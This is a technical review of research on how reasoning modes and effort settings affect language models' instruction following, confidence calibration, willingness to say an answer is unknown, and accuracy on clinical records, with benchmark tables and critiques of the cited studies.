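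Models seem to follow long lists of instructions better when they reason. *AdvancedIF* (2025) contains 1,645 human-written conversations, many with six or more instructions about tone, structure, length and content. A reply passes only if another model judges that it meets every requirement. The scores below are the percentages of replies that passed.

| Model | Minimal reasoning | Full reasoning |
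|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5 | 74.7 |

These models are newer and stronger than most of those Li and colleagues tested, and the task resembles an ordinary writing brief more than a ban on commas does. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against habits from training, and Qwen3 also followed these better with reasoning on.

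### Harm from training and harm from reasoning

Reasoning on a request can make a model follow instructions less well, and the training that teaches it to reason may have the same effect. Training on mathematics problems rewards correct answers, so a model can become less likely to follow format rules without losing any reward. A developer can avoid the first effect by turning reasoning off, but can avoid the effect of training only by choosing another model.

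*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced MathIF, a test made from 420 mathematics problems with one to three added rules, such as answering in Chinese or wrapping the response in quotation marks. Of the 23 models tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules on only 50.7% of the problems. Adding the rules also lowered that model's share of correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%.

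Fu and colleagues then trained several small models themselves. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the tension between the two abilities:

| Training | All rules followed | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.95% | 13.59 |
| Imitating long reasoning | 7.86% | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for using reasoning markers | 14.52% | 24.80 |

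The model followed few rules even before training, so these figures may not carry over to a finished assistant. Finished models show larger drops. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4% on IFEval, while the version that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored 78.7%. But the retrained model reasons before it answers and the original doesn't, so this drop combines the effect of training with the effect of reasoning before answering. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1 in *When Thinking Fails* also combines the two effects.

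Senthil Kumar's study isolates the effect of the mode, since the weights never change. It can't reveal whether reasoning training had already made Qwen3 less obedient in both modes. Separating the two effects takes results from several stages of training, with both modes tested at each stage. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* comes closest, with these scores for Qwen3-32B:

| Stage just completed | IFEval, on | IFEval, off | Length control, on | Length control, off |
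|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 73.0 | Not available | 62.6 | Not available |
| Training that adds the off mode | 78.4 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| General reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 83.2 | 73.5 | 87.3 |

With reasoning on, the two later training stages raised the IFEval score by 12 points. At any one stage, switching reasoning on or off changed the score by less than 2 points, so training mattered much more than the mode for these rules. But on the length test, which scores how closely creative writing matches a set length, reasoning lowered the score by about 14 points both before and after the last stage.

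The table has no scores from before the reasoning training, so it doesn't show whether that training made the model worse at following instructions. It does show that later training on a wider range of tasks can improve instruction following considerably. But Yang and colleagues report that the model's score on the AIME competition fell from 83.8 to 81.4 over the same two stages.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of models that call tools they shouldn't, trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, using the same data and rewards but including the reasoning step for only one. Errors increased moderately without that step and sharply with it, which separates the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning in general. The comparison doesn't show whether the harm comes from having learned to reason or from reasoning on the request. Finding out would require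 testing each trained model with reasoning on and off.

### Attention to the rules

Li and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model. When a model writes a token, each layer assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes. These attention weights add up to one. The researchers had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a rule, then calculated:

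*constraint attention = sum of the weights on the marked tokens ÷ number of marked tokens*

They averaged constraint attention over the model's layers and the tokens of the answer, excluding the reasoning. In most cases, it was lower when the model had reasoned first. On average, it dropped more where reasoning had led the model to break a rule than where reasoning had helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

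Attention to each word of the prompt drops partly because the attention weights must also cover hundreds of reasoning tokens. The difference between cases where reasoning helps and cases where it hurts is more informative. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain it, because Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on rule-following. But the published measurements come from two very small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and lower attention might accompany a failure without causing it.

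Fu and colleagues tested a related idea by adding the word "Wait" and restating the rules at the end of a model's reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed every rule on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This supports the view that models lose track of rules over long reasoning. However, repeating the rules might also help without any reasoning, which the researchers didn't test.

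### Four remedies and a simpler one

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the lost accuracy. They gave the model a few corrected examples, had it check and revise its first reply, asked it beforehand whether reasoning would help, or left that decision to a separate classifier. These are some of the IFEval results, in percent:

| Model | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Examples | Self-check | Model decides | Classifier decides |
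|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |

The examples helped some models and severely harmed others. Self-checking worked best for the stronger models on IFEval but lowered most scores on ComplexBench, and it requires a second run for every request. Models that decided for themselves when to reason did so too often, choosing it in most of the cases where it helped but also in many where it didn't.

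Li and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the classifier and trained it separately for each model it served. They ran every prompt with and without reasoning, and labeled a prompt as needing reasoning only if the reply with reasoning followed more rules. They trained the classifier on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. They call it the most consistent remedy, and it recovered much of the instruction-following performance that models lost when prompted to reason.

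But leaving reasoning off scored higher on IFEval than using the classifier for 10 of 13 models. The differences were often small, and the classifier's scores cover only half of the prompts. On ComplexBench, the two approaches mostly scored within a point of each other. The classifier was 75% to 92% accurate, but if reasoning helps on as few prompts as it did in Qwen3, always choosing "off" would be right about as often.

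When a program can check the rules, a simpler option that needs no prediction is to run the model with reasoning off, check the reply, and try again with reasoning on only if the reply breaks a rule. On the counts for Qwen3-14B, 414 of the 541 prompts would pass on the first attempt and another 26 on the second. The total pass rate would be 81.3%, compared with 76.5% with reasoning always off and 76.0% with it always on. The model would reason on only 127 prompts.

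## Confidence, and saying that the answer is unknown

A program can check an answer's word count or look for commas, but it usually can't tell whether a diagnosis, a date or a legal citation is right. For answers like these, developers often ask the model how confident it is. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence on many answers, about 80% of them should be correct.

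### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten of them. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

*ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|*

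Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%, so the gap is 0.10. It states 60% on the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%, so the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Now suppose a company sends every answer below 70% confidence to a person and releases the rest. The person checks 40 answers, which contain 18 of the 30 errors. Nobody has to check the other 60, but their 12 errors reach users, twice the six expected from their stated confidence of 90%.

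A low ECE isn't enough for this workflow. The model was right on 70 of the 100 questions, so it could have stated 70% every time and had an ECE of zero, but the company would not have known which answers to check. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model in the example scores 0.64. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

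Such a check would miss many of recent models' errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a rating above 80. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, which leaves only a narrow range in which a threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

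### Effort settings and calibration in 2026

Raising the effort setting doesn't reliably improve calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions at three effort settings. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. All of the improvement came between low and standard effort, and some of it may reflect more correct answers rather than better calibration, because the Brier score rewards both.

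In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models for figures such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, together with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. At higher effort the models gave wider ranges, but across all models the share that contained the true value didn't change significantly. The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's did so only 9.5% of the time.

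A statistical correction improved the ranges more than extra reasoning effort did. Hobor and colleagues used questions with known answers to measure how far off each estimate was, relative to the width of its range. They then stretched the ranges on new questions by the factor that would have covered 95% of the known answers. The stretched ranges contained the right answer close to 95% of the time for most combinations of model, effort and topic. The correction requires solved questions similar to the ones users will ask, which many companies have.

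Other tests had mixed results. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that more reasoning effort generally improved the ranges models gave for forecasts, though GPT-5.1 gained little. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence before and after solving each problem. The later ratings were often better, but on logic questions Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The before and after ratings aren't quite comparable because, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, the first is about whether the model can solve the question and the second is about whether a particular answer is right.

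A company that moves from low to high effort should therefore measure again how many errors its confidence threshold lets through.

### Three studies from 2025

Three studies published in 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes models better or worse at recognizing their own uncertainty.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same four base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder exam questions, and rated its confidence on a ten-band scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.042 for a version that DeepSeek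 had trained to reason. The two were about equally accurate, so the improvement didn't come from knowing more answers.

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in mode. The exception is Qwen3-32B, whose ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.207 with reasoning off to 0.063 with it on. However, the published scores for Qwen3 with reasoning on are identical to those of QwQ, a different model, on every measure and every question set, so one of the two rows was probably copied by mistake.

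Another experiment in the same study is better evidence. Yoon and colleagues made the DeepSeek-trained model answer without reasoning. Its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.150 on TriviaQA, and from 0.195 to 0.359 on a second trivia set. The comparison keeps the model's weights the same, but it may exaggerate the effect because the model had been trained to reason before answering.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference in a study with a preregistered analysis. Models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and six chat models 0.150, though their guesses were almost equally good. Calibration still depended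 heavily on difficulty. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels its findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed the hidden labels with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and was back at 41.7% at the maximum. As the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its average rating went from 6% too high to 21.3% too high. The model also increasingly overrated the certainty that various substances cause cancer.

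The early gain in accuracy is ten answers out of 300 and could be chance. The rise in the ratings is more convincing because it appeared on both sets of questions. But a model that rates a climate finding too highly has misjudged the scientific evidence. It may still report low confidence in its own guess about the label if asked, and Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask for that confidence.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models abstain, meaning that they decline to answer or say the answer is unknown, when a question can't be answered reliably. It contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or explains why it matters. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained,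 and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Two models trained to reason abstained on these questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop also appeared on math problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary information. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and used it to solve the problem. When the researchers varied one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, more reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Raising the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

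### How much of the conflict remains

The studies changed different things and asked the models for different things:

| Study | What changed | What the model was asked for | Questions | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Mostly the model, from ordinary to reasoning | Confidence in its own answer | Answerable trivia and exam questions | Better calibration |
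| Lacombe and colleagues | Token budget of one model | A guess at experts' confidence | Climate and cancer findings | Ratings too high |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Mostly the model, from ordinary to reasoning | An answer only | Unanswerable questions | Less abstention |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Effort setting of one model | Confidence in its own answer | Multiple choice, a quarter of it unknowable | Better up to the standard setting, then flat |

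The findings of Yoon and colleagues and of Lacombe and colleagues hardly conflict, because starting to reason is a different change from going from some reasoning to a lot. When Yoon and colleagues made their reasoning models continue by adding the word "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve either.

The results of Yoon and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning brings out doubts that lower the stated confidence, while Kirichenko and colleagues found plenty of doubt in the reasoning but definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally tell unsolvable problems from solvable ones but fail to say so.

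The most likely explanation is that Yoon and colleagues let the models express doubt by requiring a confidence band in every reply. Kirichenko and colleagues mostly asked a plain question, and a model that has learned to finish with an answer will do so. *ConfidenceBench* supports this explanation. Fifty of its questions concern facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a kiosk on a certain Madrid corner on a given day. When asked for a probability, models mostly gave 25%, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt that described when not to answer also made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without making them decline many more answerable questions.

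Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving one model the same unanswerable questions in both modes, with and without a request for its confidence. Until someone does, developers should ask for a confidence figure and also tell the model that it may decline to answer.

### Unanswerable questions with the same weights

*AbstentionBench* compared differently trained models, so its 24% could come from the training, from the reasoning on each request, or from both. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) separated the two by running each of 13 models with reasoning on and off. Its 300 questions were about things added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date. For a model that had neither the newer pages nor training on them, the correct response was "I don't know".

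When the models had no documents to consult, turning reasoning on significantly lowered abstention in 8 of the 13, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it in none. Most of the answers that replaced abstentions denied that the thing in the question exists. For example, one question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki first described the item in July 2025. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and older wiki pages to consult, replied that the item didn't exist and would therefore provide 0 points.

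Thakur and colleagues count a denial, meaning a reply that the thing asked about doesn't exist, as a failure. Their finding about reasoning changes if denials count as abstentions instead. Their rule seems right for most products, because a customer who asks about a new tariff and is told it doesn't exist has received false information. Software that reads the reply is even less likely than the customer to notice the error.

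Providing documents helped far more consistently than turning reasoning off. When the system retrieved five passages for each question, abstention rose in 38 of 40 combinations of model and mode, even though the passages didn't contain the answer. Seeing what the sources cover apparently makes a gap easier to notice. But when models could ask for up to two more rounds of searching, abstention fell again in 30 of the 40. Lacombe and colleagues also recommend search over longer reasoning, because search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3%. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the climate reports are online and print the confidence label right after the statement.

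Raising a model's effort setting can make it abstain less, as turning reasoning on can. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures and instructions for a household robot, and some of the instructions were impossible or ambiguous. GPT-5.4 abstained less as its effort setting rose from none to high.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found the pattern on questions that do have answers. They gave 14 reasoning models obscure factual questions and told most of them to answer only when sure. With more reasoning, the share of wrong answers on the SimpleQA test rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort.

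By contrast, xAI's Grok-3 mini gave 4.4 points fewer wrong answers at higher effort, almost entirely because it declined more often. More reasoning changed models' willingness to answer much more than the number of facts they got right, whether it made them answer more often or less. Zhao and colleagues use information theory to support Wani and colleagues' point that longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

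### How a model builds up false certainty

Suppose a model hasn't learned when a researcher received an award and writes "maybe in 2005". Because its own text is part of its input, the next sentences are more likely to mention 2005 than any other year. The model may invent a supporting detail and then repeat the date. By the time it states its confidence, its input contains several mentions of 2005 and nothing against that date.

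Zhao and colleagues found this sequence in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of the year, which was wrong, and cited a CV and a website that it could not access.

They also report that wrong answers first appear proportionally earlier in long reasoning, 17.2% of the way through at high effort and 45.7% at low effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reasoning was over eight times as long at high effort. The model therefore wrote more text before reaching the wrong answer at high effort than at low effort, and then spent much longer repeating it.

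*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested the effect of repetition more directly, using models that process images. It had a model answer a question, then reason and answer again several times with its earlier answers still in the input. After one round, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer was already close to 100%, but its accuracy had not improved. The set-up is extreme and measures internal probabilities rather than stated confidence, but it isolates the effect of having an answer already in the text.

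Reasoning can also make a second model more likely to accept an answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B judged answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct, but it accepted 57.8% when given the answers alone, and even more when also given the reasoning. A weak judge seems to respond to coherence, and an argument can be coherent even if it starts from a false premise.

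*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) turned this account into a formal model. In it, the first guess determines whether the answer is right, and each further step is more likely to support that guess than to contradict it. Confidence grows with the amount of supporting text, so it must rise while accuracy stays the same. This conclusion assumes that a language model never abandons its first guess, but real models often do.

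Their experiment doesn't support the theory either. On 47 trick questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of a small Llama model fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results can't both be true, because ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

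Yoon and colleagues provide the best evidence on when reasoning helps and when it misleads. They edited the reasoning of the DeepSeek-trained model and had it state its confidence again. Here are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning the model could see | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
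| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the alternatives were removed, leaving only the argument for the final answer, the ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. Reasoning gives the model grounds for doubt if it considers other answers, but removes them if it only collects support for one. This would explain why longer reasoning helps in some studies and harms in others. For instance, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models less overconfident on tasks with several solutions, which require looking for alternatives.

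### Training models to report doubt

Training that rewards only right answers encourages guessing, because saying "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also describes this problem. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics with this kind of reward raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy rose, but so did its confidence in its wrong answers. Kirichenko and colleagues saw abstention drop at the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version from each training stage.

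*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward so that a model has to state its confidence and pays for being wrong about it:

*reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²*

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −0.81, a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01, and a right answer at 90% scores 0.99. The model still does best by answering correctly, and when it doubts an answer, it loses least by saying so. Training has to reward both correctness and calibration, because a model rewarded for calibration alone could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

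Calibration learned this way may not carry over to other subjects. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, trained with such a reward on mathematics, became well calibrated on competition problems but remained poorly calibrated on factual questions. A company that uses a model's stated confidence to decide which answers a person checks therefore has to measure calibration on the kinds of questions it uses the model for.

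## Reading clinical records with step-by-step reasoning

When a language model misreads a patient's record, it can lead to a wrong prescription or a missed diagnosis. Records are hard to read because they are long and full of abbreviations, and they list old problems next to current ones. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested read such text worse when they worked step by step.

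### A test of 95 models

The study covers 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks come from the *BRIDGE* benchmark (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) and use text from health records, case reports and online consultations. They fall into eight types, including classifying a note, finding the drugs and diseases it mentions, assigning billing codes and writing summaries.

Each model did every task with two prompts. One told it to give the answer in a set format with no explanation, and the other told it to solve the task step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. Only the final answer was scored. The scores range from 0 to 100 and are averages of accuracy on some tasks and overlap measures on others.

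With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models (86%) scored lower. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, dropped by almost half, from 20.4 to 10.8. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues also reworded both prompts four times for four of the models, and the step-by-step version scored lower every time.

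They conclude that stronger models are more robust, but they measure each loss as a percentage of the model's own score. By that measure, the strongest fifth of models lost 5.8% on average and the weakest fifth 9.9%, with the other groups in between. Weaker models start from lower scores, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage. Averaging the published losses in points gives about 2.4 for the strongest fifth and less than 2 for the weakest. A hospital that picks a better model therefore gets more right answers with or without step-by-step reasoning, but it shouldn't expect to lose fewer of them when it uses the step-by-step prompt.

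The paper doesn't report how much reasoning hurts performance on each type of task, so we can't tell whether it hurts finding a drug name more than predicting a diagnosis. The closest evidence is that numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt", for platelet count, were more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers than in reasoning that led to right ones. This suggests that reasoning is riskier on tasks with exact quantities and shorthand, though those tasks may just be harder with or without reasoning.

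Some of the loss may also have little to do with medicine, because a model that reads the note correctly still loses the point if its answer is in the wrong format. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when reasoning, so others evidently fell short of that.

### Errors in the written reasoning

To find out what went wrong, Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning of four models for three kinds of error: claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports, omissions of important facts, and reasoning too incomplete to justify the answer.

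| Error in the reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Omissions | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

A clinical expert reviewed a random sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The expert also noticed a model treating a patient's past condition as a current one, which is an easy mistake to make with real records.

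The audit covered one task on predicting death and two on diagnosis, so it can't explain losses on extraction. Direct answers also contain no reasoning to check, so the audit can't show whether GPT-4o gets the same facts about a patient wrong when it answers directly.

Two other patterns suggest that the reasoning text itself does some harm. The step-by-step prompt reduced performance more on items where the model wrote more. For GPT-4o, the loss relative to its direct answers to the same items grew from roughly 5% to 15%. The loss was also smaller where the reasoning stayed close to the medical terms in the record. Neither pattern proves that the text causes the loss, since the model's confusion about an item could produce both.

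### Requested steps and built-in reasoning

Wu and colleagues tested reasoning requested by a prompt, which differs from a built-in reasoning mode. Most of the 95 models had no such mode. Some of the others, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason before every answer, so even their "direct" scores include reasoning. The step-by-step prompt only added a second round of analysis for these models, and it lowered R1's score by 2.1 points.

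The results also contain a same-weights comparison of the built-in mode, because the benchmark includes the original Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. These are *BRIDGE* scores with the direct prompt, first without examples and then with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | No examples, off | No examples, on | Five examples, off | Five examples, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 38.5 | 42.8 | 42.7 |
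| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 48.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 48.7 | 48.1 |

Without examples in the prompt, built-in reasoning helped every one of these models. Qwen3-8B gained 6.1 points from it, while the step-by-step prompt with built-in reasoning turned off lowered its score by 0.6 points. The result about 86% of models therefore does not justify turning off built-in reasoning.

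Five randomly chosen examples helped more than reasoning did, and once the prompt contained them, reasoning either made no difference or made results slightly worse. The most likely explanation is that much of the difficulty lies in working out what the task requires, such as whether "mild chest pain" counts as one item or two. A model can work this out by reasoning, but examples show it directly. Examples had a similar effect on the grade predictions of Gema and colleagues. For a hospital with a few hundred labeled notes, adding examples is the first thing to try.

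### Copying facts and inferring a disease

Suppose a note reads "T2DM. Metformin stopped in March. Glargine 12 units at night", and a program needs the patient's current drugs. This is an extraction task, because the right answer, glargine 12 units at night, appears word for word in the note. A model that starts to reason about type 2 diabetes may put metformin back on the list, because most patients with the disease take it. The model needs background knowledge to read the abbreviation, but beyond that, such knowledge mostly creates chances to add something false.

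Suppose a note describes a woman in labor whose waters have just broken, with painless bleeding and a sudden fall in the baby's heart rate. The lack of pain makes a detached placenta less likely, and the timing and the fall in heart rate suggest vasa previa, in which fetal blood vessels run across the cervix. No single phrase in the note gives the diagnosis, so a model has to combine several findings and rule out alternatives. This resembles tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

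Studies of built-in reasoning on tasks close to extraction have mostly found no benefit. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 on assigning standard codes to German tumor diagnoses. Reasoning didn't raise accuracy and often lowered it. It also took more than 100 times as long, at 8 to 37 seconds per question, so the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the test data. Further training on medical coding examples reduced malformed answers far more than reasoning did. On one set of codes, Qwen3-32B gave malformed answers 22% of the time without reasoning, 18% with it, and 0.42% after the training.

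Writing up a consultation also depends on staying close to the source. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models turn 326 doctor-patient conversations into structured notes, with built-in reasoning on and off. The score, from 0 to 1, measures each note's similarity to a reference note.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 |
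| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 |

Only GPT-5.4's score fell much. Two other language models rated the notes on faithfulness, coverage and safety, and their ratings of GPT-5.4's notes also fell, by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The averages give three collections of conversations equal weight, although the one with the largest drop has only ten test items. Weighting every conversation equally gives a drop of about 0.04 instead of 0.06. No clinician rated the notes, so a good note worded differently from the reference may have scored badly.

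### Diagnosis with reasoning on and off

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gain in diagnosis, though the gain has to be measured with care. The study adapted Google's Gemma 4 31B to maternal and child health and tested it on 217 pairs of related cases. The cases in each pair differ in details that change the right diagnosis. A pair counts only if the model gets both cases right, which guards against rewarding a model that recognizes a familiar picture and ignores the detail that matters. All the results below come from the same set of weights.

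| How the model answered | Pairs with both cases right |
|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 116 (53.5%) |
| Reasoning on, limited to 3,000 tokens | 98 (45.2%) |
| Same reasoning, with missing answers taken from its text | 129 (59.4%) |
| Same reasoning, with the model made to finish | 138 (63.6%) |

In the second row, the model failed to give a usable answer in 94 of the 434 cases, mostly because it was still reasoning near the token limit. A tester who stopped at that row would have mistaken these failures for evidence that reasoning harms diagnosis. In 75 of the 94 cases, the model's text already contained an explicit diagnosis, which the model usually repeated when the software closed the reasoning and asked for an answer. Raising the limit would probably have helped less than asking for an answer, since the last 1,000 tokens before the limit produced only eight more answers.

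In one case, making the model finish corrected its diagnosis from juvenile arthritis to bone cancer. In another, the model reported a hemorrhage after birth but left out the clotting disorder that its reasoning had included, a detail that affects treatment. The overall gain may also be larger than an ordinary model would show, because this one had trained on worked examples of clinical reasoning.

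*PsychiatryBench* comes closest to showing opposite effects of reasoning within one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher in thinking mode than in standard mode on diagnosis (85.0% versus 78.0%) but lower on questions about mental health (79.3% versus 83.5%), and its average across all tasks barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved overall, from 81.5% to 83.7%. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the unmodified Gemma 4 31B scored about 4 points higher with reasoning on HealthBench Professional, a test built on health conversations, but less than 1 point higher on the harder HealthBench Hard.

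Longer reasoning has little room to improve scores on exam questions. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 193 questions from a British exam for physicians, three times each in Instant and Thinking modes. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%. On diagnosis questions, the scores were 91.1% and 96.3%. When the researchers took the majority answer to each question, Thinking was right on six questions that Instant got wrong, and Instant was right on one that Thinking got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether the two modes share weights.

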